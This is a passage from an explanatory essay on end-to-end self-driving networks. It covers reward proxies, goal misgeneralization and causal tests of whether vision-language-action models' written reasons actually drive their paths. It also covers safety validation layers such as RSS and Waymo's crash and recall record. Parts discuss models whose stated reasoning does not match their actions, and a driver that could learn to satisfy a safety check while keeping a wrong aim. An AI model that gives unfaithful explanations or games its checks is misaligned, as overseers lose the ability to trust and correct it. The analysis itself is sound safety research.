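Developers can try to avoid a hand-written score. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* that causal confusion comes largely from noise in human driving that nothing in the scene explains, such as personal style or small steering errors. They therefore replace most points on the human's path with the nearest point on the lane's centre line, as detected by the car's perception. They also train the policy to keep clear of the predicted positions of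 other vehicles. The system completed 48.64 per cent of the routes in a closed-loop CARLA benchmark, well ahead of the same network trained by plain imitation.

The centre line is a cleaner target than a human path, but it is also a proxy. If a driver moves 30 centimetres to the left to give a cyclist more room, this method could erase the movement as noise.

Another option is to ask people. Raters watch two trajectories for the same scene and choose the better one, and developers fit a reward r to their choices:

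    p( A preferred to B )  =  1 / ( 1 + e^( −( r(A) − r(B) ) ) )

If three-quarters of raters prefer A, its reward is about 1.1 higher than B's. The policy then trains on r. InstructGPT used human ratings in a similar way. This method goes further than Tesla's clip grading because raters judge the policy's own proposals. They could reject the wavering plan that NAVSIM scored higher than the human's, if they saw the plan itself rather than the smoothed drive.

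Raters can reward only what they see in a clip. Suppose trajectory A is a second quicker than B but causes a crash once in 1,000 trips. A rater who watched A 100 times would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no crash, and in that case would probably prefer A. Raters also judge by their own habits. If most of them speed on clear roads, a car that keeps to the limit may look timid to them, and the learned reward would favour speeding, which developers had tried to filter out of the recordings.

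### Which misleading cues a reward removes

Practice in a simulator is most effective at correcting a policy's reliance on cues that the car itself produces, such as the dashboard brake indicator or the car's past positions. A policy that waits for such a cue before acting will hit things or fail to move, and a suitable reward will penalize both.

Cues that come from other road users are harder to remove. In a simulator that replays recorded traffic, the other cars still stop at red and move at green, as they did in the training data. The policy that stops when the cars around it stop can therefore practise there for millions of miles without anything revealing that it has learned the wrong rule. Simulated cars trained on the same recordings will probably follow the lights in the same way, so they wouldn't reveal the problem either.

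Even at an empty junction, the policy would learn nothing from a reward that ignores traffic lights:

| Reward or score | A car that stays parked | A car that crosses an empty junction on red |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Full marks, if it is a metre from any vehicle and from the road edge | No penalty |
| Gao and colleagues | No penalty, unless a replayed vehicle hits it | No penalty, if it keeps to the human's path |
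| Jaeger and colleagues | Earns nothing | The trip ends and the car loses a point |
| NAVSIM, first version | 0.58, if the reference planner drives on | No penalty |
| NAVSIM, second version | 0.69, if the reference planner drives on | Scores zero, unless the recorded human did the same |

Where a reward doesn't cover a behavior, the car still does what it learned from imitation, and it keeps relying on any misleading cues it learned that way. The policies in the first two rows learn to set off and to stop at lights by imitation. Rewards therefore reduce reliance on only some misleading cues, and they also introduce proxies of their own.

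Misspecified and misgeneralized goals need different repairs. If a planner drifts into the oncoming lane because its score ignores direction of travel, the objective is misspecified, and engineers can add the missing term, as NAVSIM's did. If a planner follows the traffic despite a correct penalty for running red lights, it has misgeneralized, and adding another term to the reward will not help. The planner needs to train on simulated junctions where the light is red and the other cars are absent or driving through. A small share of such junctions might be enough, as a small share of levels with moved coins was in CoinRun, but engineers would first have to suspect that the policy relied on the traffic.

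## Can engineers see and correct what a driving network has learned to pursue?

Engineers have to discover that a policy follows the traffic instead of the light before they can retrain it. In a modular stack, they can at least read the planner's weights, although the Tempe crash showed how much those weights leave out. An end-to-end network has millions or billions of adjustable numbers, none of them labeled, so engineers have to infer what the network responds to from its other outputs, the explanations that some networks generate, or experiments.

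### Mobileye's case against a single network

A few weeks after Musk's live-streamed test drive in August 2023, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023) argued in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?* that Tesla was choosing the wrong design. Both men lead Mobileye, which sells carmakers the kind of engineered system they recommend. They concluded that a pure end-to-end network is neither sufficient, meaning able to meet all the requirements of self-driving, nor necessary, by which they meant the best approach rather than overkill.

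Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's first requirement is transparency. On a residential street lined with parked cars, driving slowly is safer if a child runs out, but it makes the car less useful and holds up other drivers. They want society to have a say in that trade-off through regulation, which is possible only if someone can see how the car makes it. They doubt that regulators could dictate a network's exact behaviour in every situation. RDW's control over FSD's speed margin shows that regulators can dictate part of that behaviour, but the margin doesn't determine how much the car should slow down beside parked cars.

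The second requirement, controllability, means that engineers can fix a reproducible mistake immediately without making the car worse elsewhere. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua called end-to-end networks "an engineering nightmare" in this respect. As evidence, they said that attempts to improve GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, had made it perform worse. This analogy dates from 2023 and involves a different kind of system.

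Failures also have to be extremely rare. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua put the average time between failures in Musk's demonstration at roughly one hour. If they based this on a single failure, the true average could plausibly have been anything from ten minutes to forty hours. Tesla has since removed staff from its robotaxis, which it could hardly have done with a serious failure every hour. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also claimed more generally that each tenfold improvement is harder than the last, because the remaining failures come from rarer situations. The robotaxi service doesn't refute this, since it doesn't show how rare failures have become.

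They considered a single network unnecessary because developers of language models were by then adding ordinary code, such as calculators, to their systems, and small specialized models were outperforming much larger ones. They concluded that neural networks are crucial to self-driving but belong inside a well-engineered architecture. Waymo's system fits that description because it combines jointly trained parts, readable outputs and a validation layer. A Waymo spokesperson told Yoshida that pure end-to-end models "aren't enough" to guarantee safety at scale.

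### Shortcuts that are hard to trace

Muñoz told Yoshida that finding where something went wrong in an end-to-end system is "just short of impossible". Even when engineers can reproduce a fault, they still have to find which part of the training data caused it. He also expects such systems to malfunction more, because a network that receives all the input can learn more shortcuts than a module with a narrow task.

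Suppose a billboard stands just before a sharp bend on a route where a company records much of its data. A network trained on camera images could learn to brake for the billboard, but a planner that receives only objects, lanes and speeds could not. Narrow inputs don't eliminate shortcuts, however. Gerstenecker and colleagues' planner received a list of vehicles instead of images, and still learned to treat its car's rotation as a sign that the road was clear.

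Missy Cummings, a professor of AI and robotics at George Mason University, told Yoshida that end-to-end learning works well until conditions stop matching the patterns in the recordings. She also mentioned videos of Waymo cars turning into oncoming traffic and suspected that end-to-end learning was the cause, though she did not know whether those cars used it.

### What a side output shows

Tesla says its engineers can look inside the network. Teslarati reports that the company has built tools to make the network interpretable and testable, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D within milliseconds. According to a profile published with the transcript of Elluswamy's talk *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (2022), he claims that engineers can probe the end-to-end system for 3D understanding and traces of reasoning. The profile is a secondhand summary, so it is weak evidence of exactly what he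 claimed.

The talk itself describes an earlier design, in which a readable output had a different role. Tesla's occupancy network divided the space around the car into small blocks and estimated the probability that something filled each one. The planner then used these estimates to avoid obstacles, so if the network wrongly marked a block as empty, the car could steer into it. In the end-to-end system, by contrast, Elluswamy treats such outputs as auxiliary. In symbols, with h for the network's internal features, g for the step that makes them readable and f for the step that chooses an action:

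    planner that uses the readable output:    action = f( g(h) )
    end-to-end network with a side output:    action = f( h ),    side output = g( h )

Training the side output can improve the features that both steps share. But after training, engineers could delete g from the second design and the car would drive exactly as before. If f relied only on features that encode the movement of other cars, the car could drive through a red light that the side output had correctly detected and shown on the driver's screen.

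Even a planner that uses readable outputs can misuse them. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, give the example of recordings in which other cars brake mostly at intersections. A planner could learn to slow down at intersections instead of in response to other cars braking. It would then slow at empty intersections and respond late to a braking car elsewhere. An engineer who checked the lists of cars and lanes it uses would find them correct. Tang and colleagues conclude that separate modules make a system reliably interpretable only if the connections between them are causal.

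Engineers can check whether a feature affects the driving by changing that feature, a method known as activation patching. They could record the network's features at the same junction under a red light and a green one, then swap only the features that encode the colour. If the side output changes from red to green but the planned path stays the same, those features don't control what the car does.

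### Nvidia's written reasons

NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a company page about its Alpamayo vision-language-action models, claims that the models' written reasons make driving decisions "inspectable and auditable". For instance, a model might output that it will move right because a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane.

The first of these models learned from a dataset, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), that links each driving decision to its causes. Human annotators first watch the two seconds of video before a decision and list what might matter, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. They then see what the driver did, choose the decision from a fixed list and write a sentence connecting it to the factors they identified. This order stops them from citing events that happened after the decision. Annotators also remove clips of illegal or unsafe driving. Language models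 label most of the data in a similar way.

The labels are explanations that annotators and language models gave for a human driver's action, and the driver may have had other reasons. Under one labelling rule, if a car stops behind another car at a red light, annotators should give the car ahead, rather than the light, as the cause. That label is accurate, but it doesn't distinguish a policy that follows the light from one that follows the traffic.

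Nvidia then used reinforcement learning. *Training Cars to Reason*, a summary published by DeepLearning.AI, lists three parts of the reward:

- how well the reasoning matched reference reasoning, according to a grading model
- how well the reasoning agreed with the action that followed, according to simple rules
- how closely the action matched the reference action, whether it led to a collision and how smooth it was

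NVIDIA reports that this training raised agreement between the model's reasoning and its actions by 37 per cent. In 75 simulated scenarios, the model had close encounters with other vehicles 11 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a version trained without the reasoning data. If each scenario ran once, that is about 8 encounters compared with 13, so the difference could be due to chance.

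The reward for agreement addresses the problem that a model rewarded only for its path tends to ignore its own reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, explains that predicting a path directly from images is simpler than first composing a reason and then using it. But when a reason and a path agree, the path may depend on the reason, or the model may have produced a reason to fit the path it would have taken anyway. A rule that compares the two outputs gives both cases the same reward.

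### Changing the reasoning to see if the path changes

Researchers separate the two cases by changing the written reasoning and checking whether the car's path changes. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a vision-language model on about 50,000 driving samples. Each version received some combination of camera images, the car's speed and past positions, and its route. The scores below, out of 100, are for planning three seconds ahead on nuPlan.

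| What the model had | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route, with written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same, without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| The same, with a contradictory decision put into its reasoning | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Motion and route only, without images or reasoning | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and reasoning, without motion or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |

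Neither the reasoning nor the images made much difference. Song and colleagues conclude that the reasoning was a by-product and that the model planned mainly by extending the car's current motion. As on nuScenes, the result is partly due to the test, because the car's own motion is a good guide to the next three seconds. An average score could also hide large changes in a few scenes.

In another experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, they left the images unchanged but mirrored the sideways movement in the car's recorded history, so that a car that had been drifting left was recorded as drifting right. In every sample they inspected from one model, the written reasoning still supported the correct direction, but the planned path went the other way.

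Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, measured the path itself. They took four finished models, edited each one's reasoning and let it plan from the edited text. Since a model might react to any change of wording, they also gave it a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted the effect of that:

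    effect of an edit  =  distance the path moves with the edit
                          −  distance it moves with a paraphrase

The table gives the average movement in metres. The researchers also blanked the cameras to provide a scale for comparison. The last column shows how often the unedited path ended on the side stated in the unedited reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten, such as "right" to "left" | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the stated side |
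|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's stated direction usually matched its path, but rewriting its stated decision changed the path less than deleting the text did. Its reasoning therefore described the path fairly accurately but had little effect on it. A rule that rewards agreement between reasoning and path would still score this model highly.

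Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning made almost no difference, so it could plan without the text, but inserting a false reason shifted its path by 0.64 metres on average and by about 2 metres at the end. Manalu and colleagues call this effect weak because it is only a fifth of the effect of blanking the cameras, but that comparison may be too strict. If a car plans to move half a metre to the right, reversing the decision should shift its path by about a metre, however large the effect of blanking the cameras is.

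Alpamayo-1.5's path ended on the stated side in 46 per cent of cases, about the rate expected by chance. This figure may also overstate the problem, because many of the model's decisions are "nudges", which *Alpamayo-R1* defines as temporary movements to get around something. After six seconds the car may be back in the middle of its lane, or the road may have curved the other way, so the end of the path is a poor test of whether a nudge took place. Manalu and colleagues also found individual scenes in which the path contradicted the stated reason, but they do not report how common these were.

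The results are only weak evidence about the effect of Nvidia's reinforcement learning. Alpamayo-1.5, which had gone through it, responded more consistently to changes in meaning than the released Alpamayo-R1, which had not. But Nvidia lists a different underlying language model for each, so the training may not explain the difference. Nvidia also offers these models mainly as teachers for smaller networks that run in the car. A smaller network trained only on the teacher's paths would give no written reasons, and a developer who trained it on the reasons too would have to repeat the tests on it.

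### Asking what would have prevented the accident

Some developers train models on counterfactual questions, such as whether an accident would still have happened without a particular car, hoping the models will learn what causes accidents. Oh and Lee (2026) tested this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, using five open models and videos of accidents. Each model learned to describe the accident and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep its speed. One version of each model also answered a counterfactual question before choosing.

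The researchers then masked parts of the video before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. People changed their decisions mostly when the researchers hid the object that caused the accident. One of the models, trained with counterfactual reasoning, changed its decision in 52.4 per cent of cases when the cause was hidden, 54.6 per cent when an irrelevant object was hidden, and 51.9 per cent when only background was hidden. Across all the models and training methods, hiding the cause changed decisions at most about five percentage points more often than hiding an irrelevant object. The high rate for background suggests that almost any edit disrupted these models, which would make a real sensitivity to causes hard to detect.

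The counterfactual reasoning affected decisions mainly by making the models more cautious. On ordinary videos without an accident, the same model chose to stop or slow down in 69 per cent of cases, up from 25 per cent without the reasoning. A separate test on everyday driving included 2,286 cases where the human driver had moved at least 30 centimetres sideways. A model trained without counterfactual reasoning did the same in 18 per cent of them, and one trained with it in 6 per cent. Since most recorded driving is straight, a model that rarely moves sideways can have a lower average error without interpreting the road more accurately.

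Song and colleagues found a model whose plans hardly depended on its reasoning. In the models Oh and Lee tested, the reasoning affected decisions but did not make them depend on the cause of the accident. In both cases, an engineer who read only the written reasoning would misjudge what the driving depended on. Oh and Lee used general-purpose models with one to seven billion parameters, and caution that their findings may not apply to specialized driving models such as Alpamayo-R1.

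*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It tested 13 models on questions about causes in driving scenes, and the best answered 70.6 per cent correctly. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for changed scenes, but a comparison of so few models could easily miss a moderate relationship.

### A test for following the traffic

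An intervention test changes one thing in a scene, keeps everything else the same and measures what the car does. To find out whether a policy follows the light or the traffic, engineers could simulate one junction in four versions, with the lights red or green and the cars in the neighbouring lanes stopped or moving. The lane ahead stays clear, so nothing physically blocks the car. Suppose that these are the speeds at which the policy plans to cross the stop line, in metres per second:

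| | Other cars moving | Other cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Light green | 9 | 3 |
| Light red | 8 | 0 |

    effect of the light    =  average of (9 − 8) and (3 − 0)  =  2
    effect of the traffic  =  average of (9 − 3) and (8 − 0)  =  7

This invented policy responds mostly to the traffic. A policy that followed the light would cross at 9 in both green scenes and stop in both red ones, so the effect of the light would be 9 and the effect of the traffic would be 0. Ordinary recordings come mostly from the top left and bottom right cells, where both policies behave well.

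A few controls make the result more convincing. Engineers should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of a parked car, to see how much the plan shifts after any edit. They should check that the network registers the red light, to rule out a perception failure. They should let the simulated car continue to the other side of the junction, because a plan that covers only a few seconds may end before the braking begins. They should also repeat the test at many junctions, since a wrong goal should produce the same pattern at most of them.

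They also have to choose scenes in which the change ought to matter. If a car is waiting behind another at a red light, removing either the light or the other car still leaves a reason to stop. Chembu and colleagues' benchmark helps by sorting objects according to their effect on the car. Removing an "active" object would change what the car does now. A "dormant" object, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, would matter only if it did something different, and a "distractor" has no plausible effect. A sound policy should respond when an active object is removed, but not when a distractor is.

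*ReCCoVER* ran almost this test on its toy traffic grid, and Bansal and colleagues removed stop signs and vehicles from scenes to test Waymo's early planner. Manalu and colleagues later did something similar with real camera images. They erased the object a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadow and reflections, and ran the model again. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, which is good evidence that the reasoning depended on the image, but the new path did not always match it. Chembu and colleagues changed scenes only in words, for example by asking a model to suppose that a light had turned red. Most models either overreacted or kept the path planned for the original scene.

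All of these studies used research models or models that anyone can download. None of them reports testing the software in a commercial end-to-end car by changing only the light or only the surrounding traffic. Tesla could run such a test, since Teslarati reports that the company has a simulator in which engineers can test new driving models.

### Correcting a network

When Tesla had to end its coded rolling stop, it disabled one function. To stop a learned policy from rolling through stop signs, engineers have to collect or simulate suitable examples, decide how much weight to give them, retrain the network and test whether the behaviour has changed. They cannot edit its rule for stop signs separately, because the same adjustable numbers contribute to everything the network does.

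For this reason, a correction can cause a regression, which is a new fault in something that used to work. Each training step on new examples moves the numbers θ in the direction that most reduces the error on those examples. For a small step of size η, the effect on an older situation is approximately:

    step:                            Δθ  =  − η · ∇ℓ_new
    change in error on the old case  ≈   − η · ( ∇ℓ_new · ∇ℓ_old )

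Each ∇ℓ is the direction in which the error in that situation grows fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, their product is positive and the correction also improves the old case, but if they conflict, the product is negative and the old case gets worse. For example, engineers might add clips of cars waiting alone at steady red lights at night. In the United States, drivers should stop at a flashing red light and then go when the way is clear. A network that represents steady and flashing red lights in similar ways might now wait indefinitely at the flashing one.

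Developers can reduce such conflicts by mixing older recordings with the new ones. This protects only the situations in the mix, and the average error may hardly change if the network gets worse at one rare kind of junction. The extra reward for obeying red lights in *DriveZero* similarly lowered the policy's overall scores. Even retraining on the same data can change a policy's habits, as Codevilla and colleagues found when they changed only the random seed.

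Engineers can retrain a network from scratch to avoid having to undo what it has already learned. Tang and colleagues train theirs from scratch so that it learns the right connections from the outset. But retraining produces a new network, and engineers can't assume that it has kept the old one's good behaviour. Koopman told Yoshida that a Waymo robotaxi rebuilt around end-to-end learning would be "a completely different vehicle", and that any claim that its old safety record still applied would be suspect. He was talking about a change of architecture, but retraining raises a smaller version of the same problem.

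Companies can replay every known failure through a new version, which shows whether old faults have returned. New and rare faults are much harder to catch. If a correction makes the car fail at 1 in 10,000 junctions, engineers must test it at about 30,000 varied junctions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

Editing a written rule can cause regressions too. Lowering the oncoming-lane penalty to get the car past the double-parked van makes it more likely to cross the centre line on all other streets. Engineers can replay old recordings through either kind of planner to find which decisions have changed. They can trace each change in a cost function's decisions to the new weight and calculate where else that weight will affect decisions, but they need further experiments to find out why a network's decision changed.

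## Do safety checks around a learned driver contain the risk?

Even if engineers can't edit a network's rule for stop signs, they can keep the car from doing what the network proposes. Several developers put a separate validation layer between the network and the steering, throttle and brakes. This layer has to recognize a bad path in time and have a safer alternative, but it doesn't have to drive well itself.

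Engineers find a safety check easier to write than a complete driving objective because the check needs only a few firm limits, such as staying clear of obstacles. A complete objective also has to weigh comfort against delay on every street. *SafetyNet* (2021) put a simple rule-based layer around a planner trained on human driving and tested the combination on city streets. The paper's reason was that learned planners offer no safety guarantees and sometimes behave unpredictably.

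### How a check decides

Suppose a learned driver plans a left turn across oncoming traffic and outputs a position and speed for each moment of the next five seconds. A safety check first calculates whether the car could follow that path. Taking a curve with a radius of 12 metres at 10 metres per second requires a sideways acceleration of 10²/12, or 8.3 metres per second squared. Tyres can't usually provide that much on a wet road, so the check rejects the path. At 6 metres per second, the car needs only 3 metres per second squared, so the path passes this check.

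The check then compares the path with the predicted positions of other road users. If the car would be in the oncoming lane from 2 to 4.5 seconds from now, and an oncoming vehicle is predicted to reach the same point in 4 seconds, their outlines overlap and the check rejects the path. It may also test the path against coded traffic laws, such as the ban on entering a junction on red. A path that passes every test goes to the control stage, and the process repeats with the next plan a fraction of a second later.

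If the check rejects a path, the car needs a fallback, such as a slower version of the same path or a controlled stop. Engineers write the rules for choosing the fallback, and those rules can be wrong. Cruise's car was carrying out a fallback when it pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. The threshold for rejecting a path is also a compromise. If the check reacts to the slightest risk, the car will brake for false alarms, and the car behind may hit it. In Tempe, Uber's engineers tried to avoid false alarms by making the software wait a second before braking hard.

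### A safe distance with a proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye that sets limits engineers can prove a car obeys. RSS works with any driving software, including a learned driver. It turns five common-sense rules into formulas: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

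For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is:

    d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

    (or zero, if this comes out negative)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula is for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at b_max and the rear car accelerates at rate a until it responds, then brakes at only b_min.

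The paper leaves these values to regulators, so the ones in this example are invented. Both cars travel at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, the response time is half a second, a is 2, b_min is 4 and b_max is 8 metres per second squared:

    d_min = 7 + 0.25 + 28.125 − 12.25 = 23.1 metres

If the gap shrinks below 23.1 metres, the situation counts as dangerous. After its response time, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof works by induction. The car starts from a safe gap and cannot hit the car in front without first passing through a dangerous situation. The required braking then prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped.

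The guarantee depends on the assumptions. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops about 2.5 metres earlier than the formula allowed for, and the rear car may hit it. Regulators could assume that the front car might stop instantly, but the safe gap would grow to 35.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent a normal flow of traffic. The parameters therefore set a trade-off between safety and usefulness, as the weights in a cost function do, but they are physical quantities that outsiders can discuss and measure.

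The required braking can also be harsh. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, notes that such braking may be undesirable for comfort and fuel efficiency. The proof assumes that the car has measured positions and speeds correctly. To guard against sensing errors, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommend at least two independent subsystems that can detect any object.

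### Waymo's layer and Nvidia's second stack

Waymo's validation layer checks every trajectory the learned driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also "AI-based". It says the layer uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI, so it is not simply a list of formulas like RSS.

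The validation layer may miss some of the same things the driver misses. According to Waymo, the part of its foundation model that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The explicit objects that make validation possible come from the same model. If the model misses a cyclist lying in the road, the driver may plan a path over the cyclist and the layer may find the path clear. Neither of Waymo's posts explains whether the layer also has its own perception, as the "safety guardian" in Autoware's roadmap would.

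A safety check is less effective when it makes the same errors as the learned driver. Suppose the driver proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles on average, and the check misses 1 in 100 of these paths at random. A dangerous path would then get through about once every million miles. But if a tenth of the dangerous paths result from something that neither the driver nor the check perceives, one would get through at least once every 100,000 miles on average, however good the check's rules are.

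Nvidia tries to avoid this by running a second complete system. According to the company, its DRIVE AV software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in the new CLA, has an end-to-end stack that does the core driving while a conventional safety stack runs in parallel. The conventional stack has safety-certified perception and planning, and Nvidia claims that the pair provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. Because it has its own perception, the second stack could notice a cyclist whom the learned driver missed.

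The car then has to choose between two paths. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that Sarah Tariq, a vice president at Nvidia, said during a demonstration that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. This brief account from a small technology site is weak evidence of how production cars choose. If it is accurate, someone still has to decide how much extra comfort justifies a small loss of safety when the two paths differ, which is the same problem as writing a cost function. RoboHorizon also reports that both stacks ran on one chip. That could be a shared point of failure, although Nvidia says the overall design includes redundant hardware.

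Nvidia has also published a design closer to RSS. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a layer that blocks any action that could create or worsen an unsafe situation. The layer takes the car's existing model of its surroundings as input, so it too would be affected by any mistakes in that model.

| | Waymo's validation layer | Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Nvidia's second stack |
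|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | AI-based tests of each trajectory | Formulas for safe distances and right of way | A conventional system with its own planning |
| Where its picture of the road comes from | At least partly the driver's own foundation model | Whatever perception the car has | Its own perception, in Nvidia's account |
| What happens when it disagrees | It blocks the trajectory | The car must respond properly, for example by braking | The car chooses between two paths, in RoboHorizon's account |

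### What Wayve and Tesla say

Wayve has published little detail about its "safety expert sub-system". The company works with the University of Warwick on a research project that, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *DriveSafeAI*, is developing evidence for AI safety assurance methods. Such methods help decide whether a system is ready for the road, rather than checking each path while the car drives.

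Neither Elluswamy's account of a single network nor the speed margin in Europe settles whether a separate component in Tesla's cars checks each trajectory for collisions.

### Waymo's case against pure end-to-end driving

In August 2026, Waymo published ten lessons from 200 million driverless miles. In an interview about them, Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said Waymo had found that a purely end-to-end design falls short of the safety it requires from a fleet of its size, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. He argued that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't undo a mistake and try again. Like Mobileye's leaders, Waymo also objects that such systems' decisions are hard to understand.

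The same argument applies to a check that is an AI model. Waymo could reply that judging one proposed path is easier than producing a good one, and that a computer can calculate physical limits exactly. But this would be a reason to trust the layer's calculated checks more than its learned ones.

Waymo has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Axios points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators and the industry to adopt would favour a company with years of testing and driving data, and would be harder for newer rivals such as Tesla, Wayve and Waabi to meet. But Waymo has also tried end-to-end systems, so Thirumalai's judgement may rest on experience that outsiders lack. Neither the interview nor the post gives results from those trials, so readers cannot tell how far the systems fell short or whether a rival's system would do better.

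### What a check can stop

A safety check works best against a danger that is close, visible and covered by a rule. The traffic-following policy from the empty-junction example illustrates the risk that remains despite such checks.

| What the learned driver proposes | What a working check does |
|---|---|
| Turning in front of an oncoming car that the sensors have detected | Blocks it |
| Crossing an empty junction on red, with the light correctly detected | Blocks it, if its rules cover red lights |
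| Crossing on red when the perception that both parts use registers green | Accepts it |
| Keeping up with traffic at 44 km/h in a 30 km/h zone | Blocks it only if its rules include the speed limit and it has the right one |
| Waiting at a green light because the cars in the next lane have stopped | Accepts it, since standing still risks no collision |

The RSS formula for following distance, for example, contains no speed limit, so a car can speed and still satisfy it by keeping a long enough gap.

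A check that covered red lights would stop the traffic-following policy from running a red light alone or following another car through one, which are two of its typical errors. This would limit the harm from the policy's wrong aim but would not change the aim, so the policy would still wait at green lights and follow the traffic wherever no rule applied.

Checks that look only a few seconds ahead can also miss a danger that takes longer to develop. A path into a closed construction zone may be smooth and free of obstacles for the whole plan. Waymo recalled cars in June 2026 over a software defect that let them enter such zones, according to *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026), from the Albanian news site Albeu. Months later, California barred the company from the state's freeways.

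A log of rejected paths would help engineers find a wrong aim in the learned driver. If the check repeatedly stopped the car from running red lights at empty intersections, the log would show a pattern that is hidden in ordinary recordings. Engineers could then retrain the driver, but rewarding it only for getting fewer rejections would turn the check into another proxy. The driver might learn to satisfy the coded rules and keep its old aim in situations they don't cover.

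### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record for a learned driver with a separate check. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
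| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 that the benchmark predicts for the same distance. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024.

The human benchmark comes from police reports and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers adjust it for the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human injury figures because about 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. They don't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes Waymo look worse in those comparisons.

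*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied these methods to 56.7 million miles of driving. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, its main results were 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections. The peer review covered the study's method and results, but not Waymo's later figures for 271.3 million miles. Waymo publishes the data behind those later figures so that others can reproduce them, and takes its crash counts from reports that federal rules require.

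Waymo's researchers have a stake in the result, but differences this large are unlikely to come from chance or small errors in the benchmark. However, the comparison covers all human drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars with fewer safety features. Waymo says it cannot calculate a similar crash rate for alert, sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The record therefore shows that Waymo's cars crash less than average traffic, but not that they meet a standard such as Britain's "careful and competent" driver.

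It also doesn't show how much the validation layer contributed. Waymo doesn't report in its posts how many paths the layer blocks or how many of those would have led to a crash. The types of crash give only limited evidence. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent below the benchmark, but rear-end injury crashes were only 48 per cent below. A car can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, but a check that brakes harshly could also cause some of these crashes, and the published totals don't separate the two kinds.

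### The school buses

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo later identified this as the first known case of a fault that led it to recall 3,067 vehicles. It linked the fault to 12 traffic citations but no collisions.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car had stopped or was stopping for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it to clear the road. These features were not new, but they caused this behaviour only after a software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road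 users' intentions.

The cars had therefore detected something they should stop for. A wrong prediction triggered the fault, and it continued because the cars' priorities wrongly ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped for children. Waymo's remedy reversed that order. Waymo had intended the cars to avoid blocking buses, so the fault is not a clear case of goal misgeneralization. Waymo's account shows that engineers could trace a fault in a partly learned system to a particular feature and a particular change.

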